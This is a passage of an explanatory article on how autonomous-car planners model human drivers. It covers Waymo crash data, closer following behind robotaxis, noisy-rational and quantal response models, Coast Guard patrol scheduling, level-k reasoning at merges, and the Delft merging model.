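The smallest reduction is in crashes where another vehicle hits the Waymo from behind, the type over which the driver behind has the most control. This is consistent with the large share of rear-end crashes in the other review. Suppose human drivers have 100 reportable crashes over some distance, and another vehicle hits them from behind in 25. With the reductions in the table, Waymos would have 32 crashes over the same distance, 15 of them from behind. The share of crashes from behind would rise from 25% to 47%, even though their number would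 fall by 40%.

The study covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. According to ConsumerAffairs, Waymo's crash rate was below that of human drivers by 35% in San Francisco, 71% in Los Angeles and 76% in Phoenix. Austin was the exception, with a rate 4% above theirs, but that figure comes from a small sample. Only two-thirds of the reportable crashes happened in driverless operation, so Waymo's rate is based on at most about 110 crashes, and the figures for individual crash types are based on fewer. The result also depends on the researchers' judgement of what a reasonable person would report. About half of human drivers' crashes go unreported, according to The National Law Review's *New Study Finds Waymo Vehicles Crash Far Less Than Human Drivers*. Unless the comparison fully corrects for that, it makes human drivers look safer than they are.

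Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities through the end of 2025. The institute's figure is almost the same, although both calculations use mileage that Waymo supplied. Nobody can check other companies this way, because they don't publish how far their cars drive without a person at the wheel.

Crash rates also miss some serious failures, and the more recent ones were not cases of excess caution. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because they slowed down for flooded roads but did not stop. In June, it issued another recall after at least 13 of its cars drove into closed construction zones on motorways. Austin's school district also recorded 19 times that a Waymo passed one of its school buses. Of these failures, only the school bus incidents had much to do with predicting people, because traffic has to stop for a school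 bus in case a child steps out, even when no child is in sight.

### How people drive around autonomous cars

A model of human responses built from recordings of ordinary traffic describes how people behave around one another, but they may behave differently around an autonomous car.

In October 2026 Yueying Chu, Peng Liu, Ying Gao and Zhigang Xu published *Automated vehicles drive safer but induce riskier behavior in human drivers in car-following scenarios* in the journal *Communications Engineering*. They analysed existing recordings of autonomous cars in traffic. Lott, reporting on the paper for The Epoch Times, writes that the autonomous cars drove more safely and smoothly than people did. People driving behind the autonomous cars went more slowly, which the researchers counted as safer, but also followed more closely. The autonomous cars left larger gaps in front than human drivers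 would, and other drivers were more likely to cut in.

Lott suggests that autonomous cars frustrate other drivers. The researchers instead favor the explanation that people follow an autonomous car more closely because it varies its speed less, which may make them comfortable with a smaller gap. They did not study overtaking, where frustration might be easier to detect.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites several other teams that have found shorter gaps. Wen and colleagues found them in Waymo's public recordings, and Rahmati and colleagues among people who followed a specially equipped car. In a field experiment by Soni and colleagues, people also accepted smaller gaps when the approaching car was autonomous. Soni's team thought the participants were exploiting the car's defensive driving. Adam Millard-Ball had predicted such behaviour from game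 theory. If a car always yields, taking the gap is a *dominant strategy* for everyone else, the best choice whatever the others do.

Another possibility is that people haven't changed how they drive. *Beyond behavioural change* used a large set of recordings from the ride-hailing company Lyft to test three other explanations for the shorter gaps, and found that all three contributed. It also found that steady, uniform driving was important for keeping the gaps reliably short. A driver who repeatedly drops back and catches up behind a car that keeps changing speed can, with the same habits, hold a short and constant gap behind a steady car.

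These explanations lead to different predictions. If people take advantage of autonomous cars, they must first recognise them, so an autonomous car that looked like any other would get normal gaps. In that case, the problem may also grow as more people learn that the cars will yield. If the shorter gaps come from smooth driving, the car's appearance should make no difference, and people should also follow a very smooth human driver closely.

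Not every study finds closer following. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, put 63 people in a driving simulator with automated trucks. As the trucks' share of the automated traffic rose from 20% to 80%, the share of following time spent less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. People kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind other vehicles, and at the 80% level they spent far more of their time behind trucks. The gap they kept behind each type of vehicle did not change. The trucks' size may explain the longer gaps better than their automation does.

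Drivers also differ from one another. *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026) found that a higher share of autonomous cars had no significant effect on defensive drivers but may provoke some other types of driver into more aggressive decisions. An average over all drivers could hide this difference, and a planner that uses the average would be wrong about the aggressive drivers, who matter most for safety.

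Researchers know even less about how people change over months or years. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), nobody has yet collected large-scale data tracking people's behaviour as autonomous cars become more common. Most simulations treat every road user as human-like or ignore how people adapt to the cars. Players in the *Overcooked* experiment learned a program's habits within a single game, and drivers in a city full of robotaxis have much longer to learn, even if each encounter lasts only seconds.

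### Closer following and fewer rear-end crashes

People follow autonomous cars more closely, yet they hit Waymos from behind less often than they hit each other. Both can be true because a short gap causes a crash only if the car in front slows down too suddenly for the driver behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 mph, and the driver behind reacts after one second and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. To avoid a crash, that driver needs a gap of about 13 metres if the car in front brakes at the same rate, but only 3 metres if it brakes at half that rate.

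A smoother car also brakes hard less often. Suppose drivers followed it so closely that each hard braking was twice as likely to cause a crash, but it braked hard only 30% as often as a human driver. Its rate of rear-end crashes would then be 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 times the human rate, which is the same 40% reduction that Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo. However, the 30% is a hypothetical figure chosen to match that result, and the studies of following distance used different data from the study of crashes, so smooth driving is only a plausible explanation for the reduction.

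Many rear-end crashes may also have little to do with following distance. In the review of serious Waymo crashes, half of the rear-end crashes happened while the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. A driver who hits a stationary car has often failed to notice it, so their earlier following distance may not have mattered.

Close following is most dangerous when a car that usually drives smoothly brakes without warning. One Waymo stopped after detecting a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed, and another vehicle hit it from behind. In December 2025, a Waymo in Phoenix braked and moved into the right-hand lane to avoid a dog, and a vehicle hit it from behind too. To decide how hard to brake for the dog, a planner also has to predict the reaction of the driver behind, who may be following more closely than drivers do in recordings of ordinary traffic.

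## Can human error be treated as random noise?

An autonomous car's planner needs a probability for each way the driver behind might react. Roboticists often take these probabilities from the noisy-rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which people make serious errors less often than minor ones.

### The formula

In the noisy-rational model, the chance that a person chooses action *a* is

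*P*(*a*) = exp(*θR*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*θR*(*a′*)).

*R*(*a*) is the person's reward for the action, and exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. The sum covers every available action, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The *rationality coefficient*, θ, sets how reliably the person picks the best action. When θ is 0, the choice is random. As θ grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the best action.

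The oncoming driver in the left-turn example gets −1 for stopping and −3 for going, a difference of 2, so the formula simplifies to *P*(go) = 1 / (1 + exp(2θ)).

| θ | Chance that the driver goes | Car's expected reward for turning | Better choice for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −49.5 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.119 | −11.0 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.018 | −0.8 | Wait |
| 3 | 0.0025 | +0.75 | Turn |

For the chance to fall below the car's threshold of 1 in 101, θ has to be above about 2.3.

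The formula goes back to the American psychologist Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that each option has a positive desirability and that people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total desirability of all the options. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) derives the noisy-rational model from Luce's rule by making desirability an exponential function of reward. According to Decision Science News, Luce offered his rule as a simple theory with testable consequences, not as the correct account of choice. He deliberately left out the similarity between options, which matters for cars.

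Economists derive the same formula in a way that explains the word "noise". Suppose the driver perceives each reward with a random error added, and picks whichever option looks better. If the errors follow a skewed distribution called the Gumbel distribution, the driver's choices follow the formula exactly. The error in comparing the two options has a standard deviation of about 1.8 at θ = 1, almost as large as the true difference of 2, and about 0.6 at θ = 3.

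### Estimating θ from data

Researchers usually estimate θ by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the value that makes people's observed choices most probable. If 119 of 1,000 drivers go at the yellow light, the best estimate is θ = 1, and if 18 go, it is θ = 2.

Small samples are a problem near the car's threshold. Among 300 drivers, about five would go at θ = 2 and about two at θ = 2.5, so the behavior of three drivers could change the car's decision. If nobody goes, the estimate of θ is infinite, which returns the model to the assumption that drivers are optimal.

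A modeller can use the formula to get around this problem by estimating θ where mistakes are common and applying it where they are rare. At θ = 2.3, about 9% of drivers would go when stopping is better by only 1. A few hundred observations are enough to measure that rate reasonably well, and the formula then predicts a rate of about 1% when stopping is better by 2. This prediction is only as good as the assumption that errors become rarer exactly as the formula specifies. Some planners also revise θ during a drive, based on how a particular person behaves.

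### When everyone makes mistakes

So far only the driver has made mistakes, and the driver has assumed that the car will wait. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) extended noisy choice to games in which everyone errs. In a *quantal response equilibrium* (QRE), each player chooses noisily and correctly anticipates how noisy the others are. The equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning that if all the players expect its choice probabilities and respond to them noisily, their responses reproduce those probabilities. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium exists and showed that, with the exponential formula, it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero.

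A driver's expectations about the car can matter more than the noise in the driver's choices. Suppose a collision is worth −100 to the driver too, and the driver now considers that the car might turn. If the car turns with probability *q*, going is worth −3(1 − *q*) − 100*q* to the driver, while stopping is still worth −1. With θ = 2 for both sides, there is only one equilibrium, in which the car turns 88% of the time and the driver almost never goes. The car waits the other 12% of the time because a QRE assumes that the car errs too. A driver with the same θ who expects the car to wait goes 1.8% of the time, which is often enough to make waiting the car's better choice. The car's best choice therefore depends on what the driver believes, and a QRE assumes that this belief is correct.

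Friedman (2019) found that people playing laboratory games had biased beliefs about what others would do. The biases differed between roles, even though everyone observed and played the same games.

The random part of the model does not have to represent mistakes. *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (1996) shows that QRE is equivalent to a game in which rewards vary slightly and each player knows only their own. On that reading, a driver who goes may be responding correctly to something the modeller can't see, such as a lorry close behind. *EvoQRE* (2026), which uses QRE to simulate traffic, also argues that human deviations reflect basic limits on how people process information and should not be treated as mere "errors".

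### A simulated left turn

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies QRE to a left turn across oncoming traffic. The model gives the turning car three possible accelerations and the oncoming car five, with rewards that combine safety, travel time and right of way. The researchers fitted it to 819 frames from drone recordings of two junctions in Florida, keeping 30% of the data for validation and testing.

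The model let θ vary with a car's distance from the point where the two paths cross. The oncoming drivers' θ rose as they approached that point, while the turning drivers' θ peaked 12 metres from it. A fixed θ could not have captured either pattern. On the test data, the model predicted the drivers' accelerations correctly about 79% of the time.

The researchers then ran 1,000 simulated encounters with random starting speeds and positions. They compared the fitted model with a Nash equilibrium model and with a QRE model that kept its initial settings instead of learning from the recordings.

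| Model | Average time for both cars to finish | Collisions in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted QRE | 9.11 s | 19 |
| QRE with initial settings | 9.17 s | 15 |
| Nash equilibrium | 10.20 s | 23 |

Lian and colleagues conclude that their model is 1.5% more efficient than the two baselines, but their detailed results don't show where this figure comes from. In their table, the average times with their model are 10.7% shorter than with the Nash model and 0.7% shorter than with the initial settings. The collision counts are too close to show that any of the models is safer.

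Nearly all the time saved came without learning anything from the recordings. Much of it may come from how the simulation turns probabilities into movement. Far from the crossing point, a QRE car mostly follows the average of its possible accelerations, weighted by their probabilities. In one encounter, the oncoming car's most likely action, braking at 2 metres per second squared, had a probability of only 29%. The average of all five actions was a deceleration of about 0.3, so the car slowed gently, whereas the Nash car braked hard. Averaging produces smooth driving, but it can poorly describe a person at a yellow light, who will either stop or go.

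Both simulated cars also used the same model, so the results, like self-play scores, show little about how it would do with people.

### Patrol boats in Boston

The US Coast Guard has used a noisy-rational model of attackers to schedule patrols. It began doing so in the Port of Boston in April 2011, with a program called PROTECT. An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013) describe the system in *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* and believe it was the first real-world use of a quantal response model. Earlier programs that scheduled checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and air marshals on flights assumed perfectly rational attackers.

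The Coast Guard can't guard every target all the time, and attackers can watch its boats before they strike. PROTECT therefore assigns a probability to each possible patrol and draws the schedule at random. It assumes that attackers learn these probabilities but not the particular schedule. If a patrol would stop an attack on a target with probability *x*, that target is worth

(1 − *x*) × reward for success + *x* × penalty for failure

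to the attacker, who then chooses among the targets according to the noisy-rational formula. Only the attacker errs, so this is quantal response without the equilibrium. Since the attacker sees the defender's strategy before choosing, An and colleagues had no use for quantal level-k, a model that combines noise with guesses about how others reason.

The team chose θ using expert advice and simulations rather than data from real attacks. The simulated attacker concentrated on a single target at θ = 4 and chose almost at random at θ = 0.5. Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour recommended allowing for a broad range, so the team treated all values from 0.5 to 4 as plausible. It then calculated a patrol strategy for each assumed value, tested each strategy against attackers from the whole range, and chose 1.5 because it gave the best average result.

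PROTECT treats the game as zero-sum, so the defender has a strategy with a guaranteed result. Departing from that strategy is worthwhile only if attackers make mistakes the defender can exploit. In the team's calculations, PROTECT's strategy did better than the guaranteed one against attackers throughout the plausible range.

PROTECT's strategy also held up better when crews missed some of their patrols. The guaranteed strategy tends to leave several targets equally exposed, so a missed patrol is likely to make one of them the new weakest point. PROTECT's strategy usually has a single weakest target, so changes in coverage elsewhere matter less.

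The team also tested the idea on people. Participants chose which of eight targets to attack, knowing the rewards and the probability that each target had one of the three guards, and won or lost 10 cents a point. The quantal response defence scored higher than one that assumed perfect rationality with all seven sets of rewards, and the difference was statistically significant in five. To the researchers' surprise, it also did better than a defence based on prospect theory, which models how people weigh risks.

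Evidence from the port itself is weaker. Before PROTECT, patrols followed a weekly pattern, with noticeably few on one day. Afterwards that pattern disappeared, and boats visited the more valuable targets more consistently. A Coast Guard team playing attackers judged that deterrence had improved. But any good random schedule would have removed the weekly pattern, and crews received better patrol guidance at the same time. The Coast Guard did not also run a version that assumed perfectly rational attackers, so it is impossible to tell from the port's results how much the model of error contributed.

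### When most people choose the worse option

The noisy-rational model can never give the worse of two options a probability above 50%, because random errors can reduce a preference to a coin toss but can't reverse it. But in the cup-stacking experiment by Kwon and colleagues, participants overwhelmingly chose the tower with the lower average reward.

Suppose 60 of 100 drivers go at the yellow light, although stopping has the higher reward. The best-fitting non-negative θ is 0, which predicts that 50 will go. The error of 10 drivers is fairly small, but θ = 0 also predicts that half of all drivers would go in every other situation, even with a police car at the corner. A negative θ of about −0.2 would fit the yellow light exactly, but it would also mean that drivers prefer worse options in general and are more likely to go when a police car is there.

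The modeller could instead change the rewards, perhaps by assuming that drivers enjoy beating the light. That may well be true, but it explains the behaviour as a preference rather than as noise.

Another way to keep treating human error as random is to allow different kinds of error for different options. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that QRE in its general form can then fit any pattern of behaviour in any simultaneous-move game, even under strong restrictions on the errors, so it predicts nothing. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, accept that theorists must restrict the errors before data can test the theory. The exponential formula with fixed rewards is restrictive enough to test, and it is contradicted by data in which most people choose the worse option.

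### Counting the same option twice

The model's predictions also depend on how the planner lists the options. An oncoming driver who goes might pass slightly to the left or right within the lane. If the planner lists these as two separate paths, each with a reward of −3, the predicted chance of the driver going at θ = 1 rises from 0.119 to 0.213. With eight such paths it is 0.52, so counting the worse option eight times makes the model predict that most drivers will choose it.

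The same thing can happen to stopping, which is more dangerous. At θ = 2, the driver has a 1.8% chance of going, so the car should wait. If the planner lists gentle and firm braking as separate options, each worth −1, that chance falls to 0.9%. This is just under the threshold, so the car turns even though nothing about the driver has changed.

Luce's rule gives each option a share of the total probability, so adding an option takes probability from all the others in proportion to their shares, even if the new option is practically the same as one of them. A careful modeller can avoid duplicates when there are only a few distinct options. But Bobu and colleagues point out that paths through space form a continuum, in which each path has countless near-copies and some regions contain more of them than others.

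A remedy called LESS measures how similar each path is to every path on offer, including itself, and adds up these similarities. It then divides the path's usual weight, exp(*θR*), by the total. Two identical paths each have a total of 2, so together they count as one, and the driver's chance of going returns to 0.119. If the similarity between the two is only 0.5, the chance is 0.153.

Bobu and colleagues tested this with 77 people, who chose a route around an obstacle on a grid. One group could go left or right by equally long routes, and 47.5% went left. The other group had two more routes on the right, similar to the first.

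| | Share going left with one left route and three right routes |
|---|---|
| Noisy-rational prediction | 23% |
| LESS prediction | 47.5% |
| What people did | 41% |

The noisy-rational prediction is clearly wrong here. The result is compatible with LESS, but the second group had only 37 people, and the extra routes may have drawn some of them away from the left. LESS also requires a modeller to decide which features make two paths similar, and over what distance. Two paths half a metre apart may be the same choice to the driver, even if only one of them would hit the car.

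### A coefficient without units

In the formula, θ appears only multiplied by the reward. Rewards of −1 and −3 with θ = 1 therefore give the same predictions as rewards of −10 and −30 with θ = 0.1. No amount of data on people's choices can distinguish these two cases, so a modeller has to fix the scale of the rewards before estimating θ.

Researchers set the payoff scale in different ways. McKelvey and Palfrey first converted the money payoffs in their experiments to 1982 US cents, according to *Doing statistical game theory*, a guide to estimating these models by computer. Lian and colleagues rescaled their rewards to run from 0 to 1. PROTECT's θ of 1.5 applies to attacker payoffs that run from −5 to 10. If the analysts had multiplied every payoff by ten, the same attacker would have had a θ of 0.15. Because the scales differ, comparing these numbers does not show whether terrorists are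 more rational than drivers in Florida.

This matters when the rewards change, because a car has to predict behaviour in new situations. Suppose one engineer thinks that stopping is better for the driver by 2 and estimates θ = 1, while another thinks it is better by 4 and estimates θ = 0.5. Both models fit the recordings equally well, with 11.9% of drivers going, so the recordings can't show which engineer is right. Then a police car parks at the corner, and both engineers add 3 to the cost of going. The first model now predicts that 0.7% of drivers will go, so a car using it turns, while the second predicts 2.9%, so a car using it waits.

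## How far ahead do drivers reason about one another?

Two drivers can collide because each expects the other to give way. Random error explains such a crash poorly, because each driver chose sensibly given what they expected. Level-k models instead attribute the crash to the drivers' mistaken expectations. They assume that people think only a few steps ahead about what others will do.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

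Economists usually introduce this kind of reasoning with a guessing game. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who thinks the others will choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who thinks everyone else will pick 33 picks 22, and another step gives 15. Repeating the argument indefinitely leads to 0, the game's Nash equilibrium.

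In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, the economist Rosemarie Nagel (1995) reported that people's choices in the first round averaged about 37. Many choices clustered near 33 and 22, and hardly anyone chose a number close to 0. When the same people played again, their numbers fell from round to round.

The winning number was two-thirds of 37, or about 25, so a player who chose 22 came close and one who chose 33 did somewhat worse. A player who worked out the equilibrium and chose 0 did worse than either. A planner that assumes other drivers reason endlessly about one another risks the same mistake.

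Level-k models classify people by how many of these steps they take. A level-0 person doesn't think about the others. A level-1 person gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 person gives the best response to level 1, and so on. *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020) defines drivers in the same way, with a level-0 driver who makes predetermined moves that may be partly random.

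### Two drivers at a merge

Suppose two cars approach a merge side by side. A level-0 driver holds their speed. A level-1 driver expects the other driver to do that, so they yield. A level-2 driver expects the other driver to yield, so they go first.

| | Meets level 0 | Meets level 1 | Meets level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Collision | Level 0 goes first | Collision |
| Level 1 | Level 0 goes first | Both yield | Level 2 goes first |
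| Level 2 | Collision | Level 2 goes first | Collision |

Two level-2 drivers at a merge both go and collide, although each has thought further ahead than a level-1 driver. In the guessing game, each extra step of reasoning brings a player closer to the equilibrium, but at the merge it only reverses the decision, so level 3 yields and level 4 goes. The merge has two equilibria, one for each car going first, and the drivers can't choose between them by reasoning further.

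This makes the model awkward for a planner to use, because a car that misjudges the other driver's level by a single step predicts the opposite action. The table exaggerates the danger because both drivers in it decide once and stick to their decision, while real drivers have a few seconds to see the problem and brake.

### Mixed populations

A level-2 driver in this model is certain that everyone else is at level 1, which is a strange thing to believe about traffic. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) relaxed the assumption in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*. In their model, people know that others vary, but each person thinks that nobody else reasons as far as they do. The shares of the levels follow a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter, the average number of steps. An average of about 1.5 fits many laboratory games and gives these shares:

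| Level | Share of people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 4 or higher | 7% |

A level-2 driver leaves out their own level and everything above it, and so believes that 40% of other drivers are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. Suppose that going first is worth 1, waiting is worth 0 and a collision is worth −100. The driver's expected reward for going is then

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 100 = −39.4,

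so the driver waits. Under plain level-k, a level-2 driver is sure of meeting a level-1 driver, expects +1 and goes. The two models give opposite predictions for a driver who thinks the same number of steps ahead.

Drivers at higher levels also wait, because each believes that at least 22% of drivers will hold their speed. The cognitive hierarchy model therefore predicts that 22% of drivers go. Plain level-k, with the same share of drivers at each level, predicts 52%, because drivers at every even level go.

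In *quantal level-k*, each strategic driver chooses by the noisy-rational formula from the previous section instead of always picking the best response. With a rationality coefficient of 1 and the same rewards, a level-1 driver almost never goes, because they expect to lose 100 by going. A level-2 driver with plain level-k beliefs expects to gain only 1 by going, so they go 73% of the time.

The formula uses the rewards the driver expects, which may be very different from the ones they get. Raising the coefficient to 3 makes the level-2 driver more consistent, so they go 95% of the time. If the other driver is also at level 2, this consistency leads to more crashes.

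### A busy intersection in Waterloo

*Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) compares 25 models with the behaviour of real drivers, using drone recordings of a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada, around midday. The recordings contain 43,765 decision points and 3,913 road users, 264 of them pedestrians.

For every car turning left or right, the researchers set up a new game each second between that car and the vehicles whose paths it might cross. Each driver first chooses a manoeuvre, such as turning or waiting for oncoming traffic, and then a path and speed for the next five seconds. The rewards combine progress, distance from other vehicles and respect for pedestrians' right of way, with weights the researchers fixed in advance.

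There are three families of models. In the first, every driver is at level 0. Sarkar and Czarnecki thought it unrealistic for a driver to act purely at random, so their level-0 drivers are either optimists, who pick the action with the best possible outcome, or pessimists, who pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The second family mixes level-0 and level-1 drivers, and the best-fitting mixture was about half of each. In the third, drivers aim for a Nash equilibrium but make noisy-rational, or quantal, errors. None of the families goes beyond level 1, so the comparison can't show whether some drivers think two steps ahead.

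The models also differ in what a driver imagines the other vehicles doing. The driver may consider only a typical path for each vehicle, that path plus the extremes of what the vehicle could do, or that path plus random variations on it.

In the published results, the equilibrium models with quantal errors fitted best, provided they assumed that drivers considered extreme paths. But a model from the same family that considers only one typical path ranked last of all 25 when Sarkar and Czarnecki tested predictions on the quarter of the data they had held back. They advise that a car without enough computing power to consider several paths should use a level-0 or level-1 model.

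The rationality coefficient depended more on the driver's situation than on the choice of model. Its average was between 12.5 and 27.7, depending on the model, for cars preparing to turn left, and between 174 and 861 for cars in the middle of a right turn. These figures are comparable because the reward scale was the same throughout, and the lowest for right turns is more than six times the highest for left turns. A planner that used a single coefficient for the whole intersection would overestimate the rationality of drivers preparing to turn left or underestimate that of drivers already turning right.

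### A different winner

In June 2024, Sarkar and Czarnecki posted a revised version of the paper in which a different model ranks best. According to the revised abstract, the best description of drivers' manoeuvres is quantal level-k with a level 0 that simply follows the traffic rules.

Both versions describe a busy urban intersection with about 4,000 road users and 44,000 decision points, so they appear to use the same data. However, the published version has two families of quantal level-k model, while the revision has three. Sarkar's 2022 thesis evaluates 30 models, and a University of Waterloo seminar announcement mentions 41, the best of which likewise takes account of traffic rules.

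The published comparison did not include a model with a rule-following level 0, so the new winner had not been tested against the equilibrium model there. Both results can therefore be right, each for its own set of models. Sarkar and Czarnecki may also have changed the rewards or the fitting method, and the abstract doesn't separate these effects.

Such a ranking compares only the models included in the study. It therefore can't establish that drivers play a noisy equilibrium, as the 2021 publication might suggest, or that they reason upwards from the highway code, as the revision might. Both results also come from one intersection at one time of day. The finding that held in both versions is that a model's performance depends heavily on the situation.

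### Why level 0 decides so much

A different level 0 could change the winner because every higher level is built on it. It can also change how many steps of reasoning an observer counts for the same choice. In the guessing game, suppose that level-0 players pick 100 instead of averaging 50. Level 1 then picks 67, level 2 picks 44 and level 3 picks 30. A player who chooses 33 has taken one step if level 0 averages 50, but nearly three if level 0 picks 100.

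Changing the assumption about how level-0 drivers behave reverses the predictions at the merge. If level-0 drivers yield instead of holding their speed, level-1 drivers go and level-2 drivers yield.

Now suppose that level-0 drivers follow the rule that traffic joining a motorway gives way, so the driver on the motorway holds their speed and the driver on the slip road yields. A level-1 driver on the motorway expects the other to yield, and so holds their speed. A level-1 driver on the slip road expects the other to hold their speed, and so yields. Drivers at every higher level do the same, because following the rule already puts the two drivers in one of the two equilibria, where each is playing a best response to the other.

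This may be why two different theories could both come first at Waterloo. A turning driver who waits for an oncoming car may be obeying the right-of-way rule or responding to a driver who won't slow down, and a recording looks the same either way. The theories make different predictions when the rule and the best response conflict, for example when the driver with right of way slows to let the other through.

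A random level 0 isn't a neutral starting point either. Lin and Palfrey (2024) observed that a cognitive hierarchy can give different predictions for the same sequential game if the theorist merges strategies that lead to the same outcome. Battigalli shows in *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form* that the differences depend only on how level-0 players randomise.

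If a level-0 driver chooses at random, the probability that the driver goes depends on how the model lists the options. Suppose a driver either goes or waits, and a driver who waits then either creeps forward or stays put. A driver who chooses with equal probability at each decision goes half the time, but one who chooses with equal probability among "go", "wait and creep" and "wait and stay" goes a third of the time. The noisy-rational model has a similar problem, because listing one path twice makes the model predict that path more often.

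### A level 0 that reacts

Sarkar's thesis also criticizes crude level-0 rules because an encounter at a junction lasts several seconds, and a driver has no reason to keep following such a rule as the situation changes. *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) proposes two level-0 types that do react to changes. An *accommodating* driver waits if some way of waiting meets their personal safety threshold, and otherwise proceeds. A *non-accommodating* driver proceeds if proceeding meets their threshold, and otherwise waits. Neither type considers what the other driver wants.

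A level-1 driver watches the other car and works out which thresholds fit its actions so far. For instance, if a non-accommodating driver has waited when proceeding would have been fairly safe, that driver must have a high threshold. The level-1 driver then chooses a best response to the actions that remain possible for the other driver.

The researchers tested this on 1,678 encounters from the Waterloo recordings and from intersections in Germany. They counted a match whenever some combination of thresholds would have led the model to the driver's actual choice. The left turns gave these results:

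| Model | Waterloo (1,103 left turns) | Germany (187 left turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodating level 0 | 82% | 92% |
| Non-accommodating level 0 | 18% | 8% |
| Optimistic level 0 | 33% | 38% |
| Quantal level-k, better of two noise settings | 34% | 38% |
| Level 1 built on the new level 0 | 55% | 51% |
| Equilibrium with "safe enough" choices | 69% | 70% |

Together, the two new level-0 types match every choice in the data, but they would match almost any choices, because one type prefers to wait, the other prefers to go, and the thresholds are free to vary. The match is therefore weaker evidence than Sarkar and colleagues suggest that the types suit human driving very well. The general form of quantal response equilibrium has the same problem, since it can fit anything.

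A model with only the accommodating type matched more choices than any model in which drivers reason about each other, for left and right turns in both countries. Most drivers who turn across traffic give way, and a model can predict that without representing what the other driver is thinking. But the exceptions matter most for an autonomous car that has to keep its risk of a collision below 1 in 101, and this model missed 18% of left turns at Waterloo.

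In the equilibrium model in the last row, drivers accept any action that is safe enough for them, which is Simon's satisficing. This model matches more choices than the level-1 model, but only if drivers care very little about safety, with an average safety threshold at Waterloo of −0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1. Sarkar and colleagues prefer the level-1 model because they assume that typical drivers are more moderate, but they did not measure whether this is true.

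They also simulated a situation similar to the left-turn example, in which the light has just turned yellow, a car is waiting in the middle of the intersection to turn left, and two oncoming drivers are close enough to speed through. On average, the level-1 model cleared the intersection more often than quantal level-k or the equilibrium models. So did a *robust* planner, which considers every model that fits the other driver's past actions and plans for the worst of them. None of the models crashed, but success depended largely on the turning driver having a low safety threshold, as cautious drivers tended to get stuck in the middle.

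### Merging without levels

A driver at a merge can see the other car, so they don't have to deduce from first principles what its driver will do. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) base their model on this in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*. They object that game theory doesn't account for communication, treats drivers as maximisers and usually gives them only a few discrete actions.

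Each driver in the Delft model has a plan for the next four seconds and a belief, expressed as probabilities, about where the other car will be. The driver's perceived risk is the highest probability of a collision at any point in the plan. The driver keeps to the plan until this risk rises above a personal threshold, then looks for a new plan that is safe enough. The search starts from the old plan, so someone who is already braking will first consider braking harder. Drivers communicate only through their cars' movement, and each updates their belief 20 times a second.

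Siebinga and colleagues simulated pairs of cars travelling at about 10 metres per second towards a merge point 50 metres away. In one run, the cars would have missed each other by 0.2 metres if neither driver had reacted. The driver in front sped up slightly, and the gap grew to about 1.9 metres, although nothing in the model rewards a driver for keeping a gap. Real drivers also keep a gap, but a larger one. Measured from the front of one car to the front of the next, the simulated distance was 6.4 metres, while the averages at three Dutch motorway sites, for speeds of up to 60 km/h, ranged from 12.6 to 36.1 metres.

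Other runs produced a plausible negotiation. When two drivers were on a collision course, both braked for about a second, and then the slightly faster one accelerated and went first. When two drivers started level but had different risk thresholds, the one who tolerated more risk went first.

However, a small change in a driver's thresholds can change who goes first in the model. Each driver also has a lower threshold, which helps determine how much a new plan has to reduce the risk. When the researchers raised the cautious driver's lower threshold from 0.2 to 0.3, that driver went first instead. A car can't observe another driver's thresholds, so if it used this model to predict a merge, it could be as wrong as a car that misjudged a driver's reasoning level by one.

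The Delft model also still includes part of level 0. Before watching the other car, each driver expects it most likely to keep its present speed, as a level-1 driver does at the merge. But the Delft driver soon has evidence to correct this belief.

Siebinga and colleagues left the comparison with human data for later work. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023) reports an experiment in which two people merged in the same simulation. The results support models in which drivers hold a steady acceleration and adjust it only occasionally, which is compatible with the idea that people change a plan only when it stops being good enough. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023) sets a higher standard for such models, which should account for who goes first, how much room the drivers leave and how each uses the accelerator and brake, since drivers also communicate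 through small changes in speed.

The simulator experiment greatly simplified the merge. Participants couldn't steer, and each made 110 merges against the same opponent, which gave them far more chance to learn the other's habits than strangers on a motorway have. The researchers also made the merge symmetrical so that neither driver had right of way. The experiment therefore can't show how much an ordinary merge depends on negotiation between drivers rather than on traffic rules.

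## Which human errors are systematic?

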